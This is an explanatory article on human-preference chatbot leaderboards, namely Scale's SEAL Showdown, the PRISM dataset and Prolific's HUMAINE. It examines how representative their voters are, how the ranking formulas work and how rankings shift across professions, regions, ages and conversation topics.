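Outlier contributors get free use of Playground, a chat app with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Outlier's *Introducing Playground* values this access at up to $200 a month. Votes are "voluntary and unpaid", according to Janie Gu, a product manager at Scale, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

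Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how contributors vote. Suppose a contributor asks Claude for a cheaper hotel. The app may offer a comparison, which the contributor can skip before seeing any answers. If the contributor accepts, Claude and a second model answer side by side, without names. The contributor can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The app then reveals the names, continues the chat from the winning answer and suggests switching to the winning model. After a tie, it continues from Claude's answer.

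These interruptions are meant to be occasional. In a voice version of Showdown, the company's research arm offered comparisons on fewer than 5% of spoken prompts (Scale Labs, 2026).

This design has an advantage over an arena because the holidaymaker wants a hotel, whereas Arena's visitors may be asking test questions. But Playground also sets puzzles, such as persuading a model playing a pushy salesperson to break character, and awards points for solving them.

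The design also affects who judges which model. Only people already using Claude or Gemini can be asked to compare the two. Someone who always uses GPT-4.1, the most popular model in the app when Scale wrote its report, never votes on that pair. Scale chooses opponents so that less popular models also get enough votes, and its formula adjusts for any general advantage or disadvantage of being the model already in use. But Claude's regular users may still have different tastes from GPT-4.1's.

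Scale also adjusts its ranking for each answer's length, formatting and loading time. Answers that were 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and those that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The adjustments moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. The published ranking is therefore an estimate of how people would vote if answers were alike in these respects. If Showdown's users actually want long answers, the adjustment removes part of that preference from the ranking.

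### How representative are Showdown's voters?

The launch announcement, *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), criticised other leaderboards for relying on hobbyists and promised "representative rankings from a global user base". Unlike Arena and compar:IA, Scale published figures that readers can compare with this promise.

| Trait | Share of Showdown users, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Continent | Africa 8.6%, Asia 32.3%, Europe 20.4%, North America 25.0%, Oceania 2.1%, South America 11.6% |
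| Age | 55 and over: 7.4%, 45–54: 12.4%, 35–44: 22.0%, 25–34: 35.0%, 18–24: 23.2% |
| Education | Graduate 21.3%, professional 35.3%, college 32.0%, high school or less 5.1%, other 6.4% |

The users' median age was 31, and 64.8% of their prompts were in English.

Showdown's users don't represent the world's population. Nearly 60% of the world's people live in Asia and nearly a fifth in Africa, about twice those continents' shares of Showdown users. North Americans' share of users is more than three times their share of the world's population. People aged 55 and over also make up a much smaller share of users than of adults in France or the United States.

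Scale overstates the users' education. It says that 88.6% have a college degree, a total that combines the graduate, professional and college groups. But Scale defines the college group as people currently enrolled on a course, so many of them have no degree yet. The share with a completed degree may be closer to 57%, the total for the other two groups. The users are still clearly well educated, since most adults in most countries have no degree.

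"Representative" could also mean representative of people who use chatbots. Chatbot users are probably younger and better educated than the public, so Showdown may come closer to representing them, but Scale gives no figures for chatbot users to compare with its own. Showdown's voters also differ in a way that Scale's table doesn't cover, because they have signed up to a platform for AI training work, and some have been paid to judge AI answers by a company's rules. Outlier describes them as an "elite network" of experts. That description helps Scale sell training data, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Showdown's voters are ordinary users.

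Scale has good evidence that no small group dominates the vote. It verifies users and allows each person one account. People with fewer than 20 comparisons made 95.3% of all comparisons, whereas on Arena the most active 1% of network addresses cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. Making few comparisons doesn't show that someone is a casual user, because the app decides when to offer one, and a person who chats with AI all day may still see only a few. Scale nonetheless concludes that Showdown's users are casual users, not enthusiasts, partly because about 60% had made three comparisons or fewer.

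Because Scale knows its users' traits, it can publish separate rankings for different groups. Gu reported that ChatGPT and Claude tied for first place on most continents, and that Gemini joined the tie in Africa, in Oceania and among users over 50. Gemini's place in these ties may reflect the groups' small size more than their tastes. Africa and Oceania have the fewest users, and people over 50 are a small group too. Scale counts a model as beaten only when the confidence intervals of the two scores don't overlap. Fewer votes make the intervals wider, so more models tie for first.

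Scale could also use these traits to weight its overall ranking towards a chosen population. The formula in its technical report counts every vote equally, so the overall ranking reflects whoever uses Playground.

Scale has a commercial interest in Showdown. It sells data and evaluation services, and Outlier lists OpenAI and Meta, whose models appear on the leaderboard, among the companies whose AI its contributors train. Showdown also competes with LMArena, so "representative" is partly a sales claim. Scale promises not to share the votes behind the ranking with outsiders, and to wait 60 days before it sells or shares similar data. This makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the leaderboard, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking the results as they can with compar:IA's published votes.

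### Do professions prefer different models?

Scale's records allow a direct test of whether the make-up of the pool matters. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used 108,176 comparisons made between May 2024 and November 2025. They took each voter's latest job title from a résumé and used a language model to sort the titles into 12 professions.

They then fitted two versions of the ranking formula. The smaller version gives each AI model a single strength for everyone, with adjustments for style. The larger version also includes profession, so a model can be stronger among lawyers than among software engineers. The larger version will always fit the votes at least as well, because it has more numbers to adjust. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether it fits better than those extra numbers would achieve by luck:

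LR = 2 × (ln L of the larger version − ln L of the smaller version)

Here L is the probability of the votes people cast under a given version. The larger version had 209 extra parameters (degrees of freedom). LR was 392.62. If profession made no difference, it would average about 209 and exceed 244 only about one time in twenty.

Topic explains only part of the difference between professions. Engineers ask more about software and doctors more about medicine, but when the researchers controlled for the topic of the prompt, LR fell to 304.65, which is still far too high to be luck.

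This is good evidence that the ranking depends on who votes. It doesn't establish that a doctor and an accountant would disagree about the same two answers, because they were judging answers to different questions. Controlling for broad topics can't fully solve this. Gu and colleagues found that, within the topic of health, healthcare professionals ask about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people ask about sleep and exercise. The rankings may therefore differ because one model is better at the harder questions. The standard test also treats every comparison as independent, although one person can supply several, which can make LR too high.

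### How large is the difference?

A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be luck, but it may still be small. Suppose engineers prefer model A to model B 52% of the time and everyone else is split 50–50. That gap is two percentage points whatever the sample size, but a larger sample measures it more precisely. Researchers usually call a gap significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

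| Votes from each group | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 points | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point | 2.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.3 points | 6.3 |

The gap would be indistinguishable from chance with 500 votes from each group and unmistakable with 50,000, even though the engineers' preference for model A would be equally strong in both cases. Scale had more than 100,000 comparisons, so it could detect very small differences between professions.

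The published figures allow a rough estimate of the size. If the two models in each comparison were evenly matched, a vote's typical shift away from the shared ranking, on the Bradley–Terry scale, would be

√((392.62 − 209) / (108,176 × 0.25)) ≈ 0.08

That is about 14 Elo points, or a change from 50% to 52% in a model's chance of winning. Controlling for topic reduces the shift to about 10 points. The true figures may be somewhat higher because uneven contests and ties provide less information about preferences, but repeated votes by the same people would lower them.

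A shift of 14 points could matter at the top of the table, though not to someone choosing between a leading model and a weak one. In September 2025 GPT-5 Chat led Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points. By May 2026 Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 less than one point apart, with about 45,000 and 55,000 votes. A modest change in the mix of professions could put either model ahead.

A small average difference can also hide larger differences in particular areas, apparently including coding. Gu and colleagues ranked models on 32,535 coding comparisons, separately for software engineers and everyone else. They report a "huge bump" among engineers for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, with and without extended thinking. Both rankings give Llama 4 Maverick the same fixed score, so the bump means that these models led Llama by more among engineers, who may have liked Claude more or Llama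 less.

Coding also makes up a larger share of Showdown than Scale first suggested. The September 2025 report classed 12.4% of prompts as coding and described the typical prompt as everyday conversation. In the later analysis, coding accounted for 30% of comparisons, perhaps because the researchers used a broader definition.

Engineers may be better at spotting code that will fail, or they may ask for harder things. For instance, they ask more often about managing large systems, while other people ask more about spreadsheets and AI tools. Either way, a software company choosing an assistant for its engineers should prefer the engineers' ranking. Other people's ranking may be a better guide for someone writing a first spreadsheet formula.

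## PRISM: 1,500 recruited people from 75 countries

Arena, compar:IA and Showdown rank models using votes from whoever decides to vote. For PRISM, a preference dataset from 2023, researchers decided what mix of people they wanted and then paid people to take part. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 of them went on to talk to chatbots and rate the answers. The dataset links each rating to its rater's survey answers, so other researchers can compare the ratings of different groups, which Arena's published votes don't allow.

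The team, led by the University of Oxford, steered most conversations towards subjects people disagree about. It reasoned that a developer needs many points of view to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion, but not to check that it knows the capital of France.

### Recruiting through Prolific

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research studies for money. They completed the task in November and December 2023, taking 70 minutes on average, and earned £9 an hour. They had to speak fluent English and use a laptop or desktop computer. Their Prolific profiles also had to show that they lived in the country where they were born, a rule meant to keep expatriates from filling the national samples.

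About 100,600 Prolific workers met the conditions on language and birthplace, and 69% of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. A single open invitation would have produced a mostly American and British group, so Kirk and colleagues divided recruitment into 33 studies.

| Where | Studies | People | How the team set the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 386 | Matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender |
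| United Kingdom | 1 | 341 | Matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender |
| Rest of the world | 31 | 773 | Places shared out between regions; 25 studies also balanced men and women |

Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the US and the UK. The team planned for 300 people in each, but two cyberattacks on its website interrupted some participants. Prolific gave their places to others, and many of the original participants later returned and finished. Every other country had a limit of 100 places.

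PRISM could only recruit people who were on the platform, even with quotas. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. The one study covering Asia recruited 18 people, who lived in Japan and South Korea, and no PRISM participant lived in India or China.

Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38. MLCommons, the industry body that hosted the conversations, uses the second figure in *Introducing PRISM*. The two figures differ because some Prolific profiles were out of date or wrong, and 12% of participants turned out to live outside their country of birth. Nineteen participants were born in Nigeria, but none lived there. Twenty-three of the birth countries had only one participant each, and nearly half of all participants lived in the US or the UK.

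The participants were more alike in other ways than the number of countries suggests. About 65% were white, 59% had at least a bachelor's degree and 7% were 65 or older. Half had no religion, 31 people were Muslim and five were Hindu. Almost 99% of the text is in English. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the group is skewed towards white, Western and educated people. It is still far more varied than some earlier groups. In one influential dataset from Anthropic, 28 people in the US gave more than 80% of the feedback.

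The census-matched British sample was fairly close to the census, but the American one had too many white and middle-aged people. The researchers could improve the match by leaving some people out, which reduced the samples to 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. The remaining differences were within about seven percentage points.

A sample of 300 is too small to match a census on several traits at once. The team calculated that a matching sample would include only 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. The team also did not match participants on education, income or politics, any of which could affect how people rate an answer about immigration. As in any quota sample, everyone had chosen to join the platform and then to take part in this study.

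### The survey and the conversations

In the survey, about 84% of participants had used a language model, but only 7% used one every day. While 28% called themselves very familiar with language models, 10% said they were not familiar at all. If Arena's voters are mostly enthusiasts, as many people assume, PRISM's participants were less enthusiastic.

Participants also wrote a few sentences about their own values and about how an AI should behave, then used sliders to rate how important various qualities were to them. Most agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, and these qualities averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. Participants disagreed much more about whether an AI needs to reflect their values, with scores spread widely on both sides of an average of 54.

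The team asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them or their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Participants held 8,011 conversations in total.

Suppose a participant chooses a controversial conversation and asks whether the UK should rejoin the European Union. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answer anonymously. The participant rates each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which records a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The participant then has to continue with the highest-rated model for at least one more turn. At each later turn, that model gives two answers and the participant rates both. PRISM collected 68,371 ratings this way.

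A rating contains more information than a vote, because scores of 90 and 20 indicate a stronger preference than scores of 52 and 50. But people use sliders differently. In *PEARL* (2026), a later study of personalised AI, participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Some people may be generous, and others may give low scores because all the models answer their questions badly. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The problem is smaller for model rankings, which depend mainly on which answer each person rated higher. Kirk and colleagues got the same order of models whether or not they adjusted for each person's use of the slider.

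The researchers told every model to keep its answers to about 50 words, to stop models from winning by writing more and to avoid tiring the participants. Many models wrote more than that, and the average answer was 89 words.

### Do different people ask different questions?

Kirk and colleagues first studied whether people from different backgrounds start different conversations. They used software to group the opening prompts by meaning. About 70% of the prompts fell into 22 topics, including job hunting, religion, abortion and recipes, and the rest didn't fit any group. For each topic, they estimated how much a person's gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion changed the chance of raising it, controlling for the type of conversation.

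This gave 638 estimates, each linking one trait to one topic. Of these, 73 (11%) were statistically significant at the 99% level, and chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to discuss gender and LGBTQ+ identity. People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from almost anywhere else.

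The type of conversation participants were instructed to have affected their topics more consistently than identity did, with 37 of its 44 estimates significant. Together, identity and conversation type explained an average of only 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a given topic. This figure may understate the importance of identity, because the measure tends to be low for rare events and most topics were rare. Still, someone's age, ethnicity and birthplace would not help much to predict what they will ask.

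Participants sometimes asked the same question. Fourteen people, half of them religious, asked whether God exists in almost identical words. Three of them got the one-word answer "yes" from the same model and rated it 71, 17 and 17.

PRISM contains 40 cases in which different people rated the same answer to the same prompt. The gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged 35 points. When one person rated two identical answers, the gap averaged only 6 points, which suggests that the larger gap does not come only from careless use of the slider. However, those two answers nearly always appeared on the same screen, where it is easy to give them similar ratings. The 35 points also include differences in how people use the slider.

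People can be less consistent than the 6-point figure implies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave the same model's answer to the same prompt ratings 15 to 90 points apart. The search excluded smaller gaps, so the count doesn't show how common such inconsistency is. But some of the apparent disagreement between people in PRISM probably comes from individuals who would give a different rating on another day.

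### How far the ranking moves

The second study ranked the 21 models and then checked how the ranking changed with the participants. Kirk and colleagues counted each pair of ratings on the same screen as a contest, with a tie if the scores were within five points. They then ranked the models using a method related to Google's early system for ranking web pages, rather than the Bradley–Terry model.

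The method scores each model by the share of time an imagined group of people would spend using it over a very large number of steps. At each step, the group considers a randomly chosen rival to its current model and switches with a probability equal to the rival's share of wins against that model. If there are only two models and A wins 60% of their contests, A's score is 0.6. With 21 equally good models, each would score 1/21, or about 0.048.

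The main ranking used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, split equally among the three conversation types. Command, from the Canadian company Cohere, came first. Google's PaLM 2 was second and Anthropic's Claude Instant third, followed by Zephyr 7B, a small open model. GPT-4 Turbo was fifth and GPT-4 ninth.

Some models did much better or worse in particular regions. The table combines the overall order with the shifts that Kirk and colleagues highlight.

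| Model | Overall rank | Group | Rank in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 2 | United States | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | Asia | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | Africa | 7 |

Another part of the same study gives a reason to be cautious about these seemingly large shifts. The researchers drew 100 people at random from the whole pool, ranked the models using only those people's ratings, and repeated this 1,000 times. The top ten models' scores varied so much between draws that no clear order remained among them.

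This happens because a sample of 100 people yields only about 14 contests between each pair of models, so a model's share of wins against a given rival has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With all 1,246 people, there are about 168 contests per pair and the standard error is about 4 points.

The African group contains at most 118 people and the Asian group at most 60, and random groups that small would also produce noisy rankings. The seven-place moves by Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B could be largely due to chance, especially as mid-ranked models tend to have similar scores. PaLM 2's fall among Americans is more credible because it comes from around 300 people. HUMAINE, a later project, tested differences between groups with a much larger sample.

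The regional labels are also misleading. The team grouped people by birthplace, and 91 of the 118 people born in Africa were born in South Africa. Only 18 participants lived in Japan or South Korea, so most of the 60 people born in Asia lived outside those two countries.

There is better evidence that the subject of the conversation changed the ranking, because the same people had more than 2,200 conversations of each of the three types. Zephyr 7B ranged from second to ninth place, doing well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything. Claude 2 ranged from sixth to thirteenth, with the opposite pattern. Changing the instructions may therefore change the ranking as much as recruiting different people.

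### When one group chooses for everyone

The third study tested what happens when a small group chooses a model that everyone then has to use. The researchers did this separately for the American and British samples. For the US, the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw a group of people at random. The group could be 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole US sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.
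2. Average the group's ratings of each model and pick the model with the highest average.
3. Calculate how the whole US sample rated that model. Then do the same for people who are not men, people who are not white and people under 45.
4. Repeat with new random groups, to see how often each way of drawing a group leads to a good or bad choice.

The researchers counted one way of drawing groups as better than another only if it was at least as likely to pick a model that people rated 65 or more on average, at least as likely to pick one they rated 70 or more, and so on for every level of satisfaction. They then repeated the comparison using how often people gave a model the highest rating when it was on their screen.

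Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. A group of 100 men also made a worse choice for the US sample as a whole than 100 people drawn from everyone. In general, when all the people choosing came from one demographic group, people outside it got a model they liked less.

White-only groups seemed to choose better for the US sample as a whole than mixed groups of the same size, but worse for people who were not white. This may seem surprising, since the mixed groups represented the whole sample more accurately.

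An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that 75% of a population is white. White people rate model X at 72 and model Y at 66 on average, while everyone else rates X at 60 and Y at 70. The average for the whole population is

X: 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 60 = 69

Y: 0.75 × 66 + 0.25 × 70 = 67

X is therefore slightly better for the population as a whole. But a mixed group has only a 2-point difference to detect, and with 100 people it will sometimes pick Y by chance. A white-only group has a 6-point difference to detect and will rarely miss it. Suppose also that the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points. The results are then roughly as follows:

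| Who chooses | Chance of choosing X | Average rating, everyone | Average rating, people who are not white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people from everyone | 79% | 68.6 | 62.1 |
| 100 white people | 99% | 69.0 | 60.1 |

The white-only group raises the population average by 0.4 points but leaves the minority 2 points worse off. Kirk and colleagues don't establish that this happened in PRISM, but it is a natural explanation. The example also shows that the population average can improve while a minority loses, even when a developer measures everything correctly.

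Even the most popular model in the US sample received the highest rating in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared. That is still a strong result, since choosing at random among four answers would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one model to suit everybody. They are probably right, but the 45% figure is weak evidence for it, because one person may prefer Claude's answer about religion and Command's answer about recipes, and even a model that everyone likes best overall will sometimes give a poor answer.

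Like the regional rankings, the third study included few people, with only about 300 in the whole US sample for this analysis. As with Showdown's comparison of professions, it also can't show whether men and women want different things from the same conversation or have different conversations.

The PRISM researchers wanted to know what happens when a developer trains a model on one group's feedback. They said that training models was beyond the scope of the project, so they used people's choices among finished models as a stand-in. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) did train models on feedback from separate groups. Models trained on women's feedback wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' feedback showed more emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. These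 differences were consistent across seven model architectures, so who gives the feedback affects how a trained model behaves as well as which finished model is preferred.

### Why GPT-4 did worse than on Arena

OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, while open models such as Zephyr 7B did better. Kirk and colleagues compared the 14 models that appeared in both datasets. They drew 80 contests for each pair of models from each dataset, ranked the models with the same method, and repeated the process 1,000 times. Rafael Mosquera, an engineer on the project, told MLCommons that he found it "very surprising" that people rated GPT-4 below a much smaller model.

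Arena and PRISM differed not only in who took part, but also in what people discussed, what the models could write and why people took part. Any of these differences could help explain why GPT-4 did better with Arena's technical crowd than with PRISM's more varied group.

Arena's visitors asked many questions about code and other practical tasks, whereas PRISM's participants mostly discussed values and controversies. This difference probably affected the rankings, since Zephyr and Claude 2 moved by several places within PRISM depending on the subject. But GPT-4 ranked ninth or lower in all three conversation types, including the one where people could ask anything, so controversial subjects alone don't explain its low rank. A lack of coding questions might, because participants who could choose any subject tended to ask about films, recipes and travel.

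The 50-word instruction is another possible cause. In PRISM, every extra 100 characters went with a rating about 2.7 points higher, so a model that stayed within the limit could lose to one that exceeded it. Answers with lists scored about 7 points higher, while answers with line breaks scored about 11 points lower and refusals about 9 points lower. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, but a small advantage that recurs in every conversation can still move a model up the ranking.

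Participants' incentives also differed. An Arena visitor can leave after one vote, but a PRISM participant had to keep talking to the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues say they can't rule out that some participants gave the best score to a rude or opinionated model because it would be more fun to argue with. PRISM's pay may also have attracted people who wanted to finish quickly, while Arena attracts people curious about the models.

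GPT-4 didn't rank above ninth in any of the seven regional groups, including the American and British ones. If participants' nationalities were the main reason for its low rank, at least one group would probably have placed it higher. This is weak evidence that the task, or something Prolific workers everywhere have in common, explains much of the gap. To isolate the effect of the voters, researchers would have to show the same prompts and answers to PRISM participants and arena voters.

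### Later work with PRISM

The PRISM ranking is no longer useful for choosing a chatbot, because the team chose its 21 models in 2023 and companies have since released much stronger ones. People may also disagree about newer models in different ways. For example, refusals lowered ratings in PRISM, so a model that refuses less often could reduce some differences in ratings between groups and create others.

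Researchers still use PRISM because few other datasets record so much about each person. According to *PEARL*, it remains the only public dataset in which the same person fills in a survey of preferences and rates several models' answers to one prompt on a numerical scale. *PRISM-X* (2026) builds on it to test personalised training with real and simulated users.

*PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on the pooled ratings of 1,113 participants, then tested it on 278 others. The model correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, so the pooled ratings reflect some shared taste. Not all of the errors reflect disagreement between people, because a person's own ratings can be inconsistent and the reward model is imperfect.

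PRISM's participants rated answers to their own questions, and LMArena argues that people judge such answers better than outsiders would. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) tested whether this matters by having new raters score PRISM conversations. Those who read the conversations gave scores that differed from the original participants' by an average of only 0.4 points. Those who heard them as audio scored the answers about 7 points higher. We can't tell from these averages whether an outsider would choose the same answer as the person who asked. But reading or hearing an answer affected the overall level of the scores more than having asked the question did.

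## HUMAINE: a stratified pool in the UK and US

Prolific, whose platform supplied PRISM's participants, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE. PRISM included people from many countries but had too few in most regions to separate real differences in taste from chance. HUMAINE covers only the UK and the US, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each of 22 groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes its design and a ranking of 28 models from 23,404 participants.

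All three authors work for Prolific, which makes its money by selling access to its participants, including to AI companies. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes the leaderboard and the company's "verified participants" on the same page. Prolific therefore gains if people believe recruited voters rank models better than volunteers do. It has published the votes, so outsiders can check the rankings, but it keeps the conversations private.

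### Recruiting 22 groups

Prolific recruited a stratified sample, with a target for each group.

| Trait | UK groups | US groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | Asian, Black, White, Other | African American, Asian, Hispanic, White |
| Politics | Conservative, Greens, Labour, Liberal Democrats, Reform UK | Democrat, Independent, Republican |

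*HUMAINE* (2025), Prolific's announcement of the first results, gives a target of about 1,000 participants per group. The groups overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them and could complete the task once for each, paid £9 an hour.

Equal targets give small groups, such as Green supporters, enough votes to study. But Prolific set no targets for gender, education, income or technical experience. Everyone in the sample had also joined a website for paid online studies. A 70-year-old who does that is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age, so HUMAINE may understate how much older people differ from younger ones.

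The figure of 23,404 participants may also overstate the number of different people. An earlier version of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* gave 21,352 participants, which is exactly the number of completed feedback forms in the 2025 announcement. The final paper reports 119,890 judgements, at five per comparison, which makes 23,978 comparisons. That is barely more than one per participant, although people could take part several times. Prolific's *Product Updates* then gave a total of nearly 27,000 evaluators for 2025, but by June 2026 the company was counting 23,707 people. The most likely explanation is that the earlier totals were counts of completed comparisons. Repeat votes from one person provide less information about a group than the same number of votes from different people.

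### One conversation with two models

Participants chose a subject from their work, studies, hobbies or daily life and discussed it with two unnamed models side by side. They had to send at least three messages before voting, and the median conversation had six turns. The task took about 15 minutes.

Each message went to both models at once. If one model's reply is a question about which country you want to visit and the other's is a plan for a week in Italy, your answer of "Portugal" goes to both. This keeps the two conversations comparable. But it differs from normal use, because people can't follow up on one answer without sending a possibly confusing message to the other model.

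At the end, participants made five judgements, choosing one model or a tie each time:

- how well the model did the task and reasoned
- its communication style
- how smoothly it adapted to the conversation
- its trustworthiness, ethics and safety
- which model was better overall.

Prolific derived the first four from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Many of those ratings were correlated, so the researchers merged them. During the main study, an AI model checked for people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. Participants were removed after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

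Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport at 8.8%. About 72% of conversations were requests for information, and only 2.4% for technical assistance. On Arena, coding and mathematics still made up 17% of English prompts in 2025. A difference between the two leaderboards could therefore come from what people asked as well as who they were.

### How the ranking formula works

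HUMAINE extends the Bradley–Terry model with terms for ties and for the voter's demographic groups. Prolific fits the model to all the votes together, but estimates separate values for each of the five judgements.

Each model has a base strength, θ (theta). It also has an adjustment for each group, which is positive if that group likes the model more than other groups do. For a particular voter, the advantage of model A over model B is

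η = (θ_A − θ_B) + α × (u_A − u_B)

Here η (eta) is the advantage, and u_A and u_B are the sums of model A's and model B's adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The constant α (alpha) is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and stops the combined adjustment from growing merely because there are three traits. If Prolific doesn't know a voter's politics, the political adjustment is zero.

The advantage then determines the chance of each result:

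P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, so that the three chances add up to 1. The number ν (nu) controls how common ties are. It is high for trust, ethics and safety, where 65% of judgements were ties, and low for the overall winner, where only 10% were.

Suppose A has a base strength of 0.10 and B has 0. Younger voters add 0.30 to A's strength, voters over 55 subtract 0.30, and all the other adjustments are zero. With ν at 0.22, the formula gives these chances:

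| Voter | η | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 0.27 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Aged 35–54 | 0.10 | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| Aged 55 and over | −0.07 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

A is the better model by base strength, but voters over 55 prefer B.

Estimates for small groups can be far off by luck, so the calculation pulls them towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. A simple version for one group is

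share of the gap kept = d² / (d² + s²)

where d is the typical size of real differences between groups and s is the standard error of this group's result. Say that real differences are typically 3 percentage points and that one group favours a model by 10 points more than everyone else. With 100 votes, s is 5 points and the calculation keeps 26% of the gap, or 2.6 points. With 1,000 votes it keeps 78%, or 7.8 points.

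HUMAINE estimates the typical size of group differences from the votes, separately for age, ethnicity and politics. Each adjustment is

adjustment = τ × (r − average r)

where r is a raw value for that group, which starts out as a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and the average covers all the groups on the same trait. The multiplier τ (tau) sets how large the adjustments for that trait can get. If age groups disagree consistently, τ for age grows and the age adjustments grow with it. Before any votes come in, the average value of τ is 1/12, which corresponds to a shift of about 17 Elo points. Large group differences therefore appear in the results only if the votes support them strongly.

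Finally, HUMAINE uses post-stratification to make the ranking stand for the population:

population strength = θ + α × (sum of w × adjustment over all groups)

where w is a group's share of the population for that trait. In the example, if 25% of adults are aged 18–34 and 40% are 55 or over, the weighted age adjustment is 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.30 = −0.045. A's strength falls from 0.10 to about 0.07. Petrova and colleagues describe all the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks which party people support, so the political shares presumably come from somewhere else.

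A model's published score is the number of points it would earn in a tournament where every model meets every other once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 28 models, the maximum is 27. The margin of error comes from the spread of scores when the calculation is repeated with many sets of model strengths that fit the votes about equally well.

The formula adds the three adjustments together, so being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. Petrova and colleagues tested this by checking whether combinations of traits had unexpected tie rates. In the US, the largest deviation from the expected rate was 2.0 percentage points, in a comparison where some combinations had only about 170 votes. A 10% tie rate from 170 votes has a standard error of 2.3 points, so this could easily be chance. In the UK, the largest deviation was 8.5 points, but one combination,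 Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 votes. The test gives little reason to reject the formula, but it is also a weak test, because two groups can vote for a tie equally often and still prefer different models.

### Age moved the ranking most

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% chance of being the best of the 28 models, and DeepSeek's V3 ranked second. The margins of error overlapped heavily among the models below them, starting with a group that included Mistral AI's Magistral Medium and two versions of xAI's Grok.

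Petrova and colleagues then compared each model's rank within a group to its overall rank. On average, the two ranks differed by 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The difference was most striking for Magistral.

| Voters | Magistral's rank, US | Magistral's rank, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 1 | 2 |
| Aged 55 and over | 5 | 10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as voters' age increased and ranked first among older voters in both countries. A different model would have won if HUMAINE had recruited only young Americans.

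Older voters also declared ties more often. For the overall winner, the tie rate rose from 9.7% among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those 55 and over. On task performance it rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell how useful two models are. Older people may also be more willing to admit that they see no difference.

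The ranking also depended on the question asked. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on communication style. Magistral came second on adapting to the conversation and twelfth on trust, ethics and safety. These gaps are as large as those between age groups, although the trust ranks are less reliable because that question produced many ties.

Prolific wrote in its 2025 announcement that the differences between groups were too small to "fundamentally alter" the top of the ranking. This is a fair description of Gemini's lead, but less so of the places below it.

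### How much of a rank shift is chance?

A handful of votes can swap the ranks of two models with nearly equal scores, and the ranks don't show how close the scores were. Leaderboards often publish a margin of error for each model's score but not for its rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) argue in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that ranks need one too. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that many apparent differences in rank in human preference data are too small to distinguish from chance.

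A rough calculation shows how far chance alone could move HUMAINE's models. With about 2,000 comparisons in a group and two models in each, a typical model has about 140 contests. Its share of wins then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Suppose that every group has exactly the same tastes, and that the models' true win shares are evenly spaced. If someone ranked the models using only one group's raw votes, a model in the middle of the table would move by about this much:

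| True gap between neighbouring models | Average movement by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 places |
| 2 points | 2 places |
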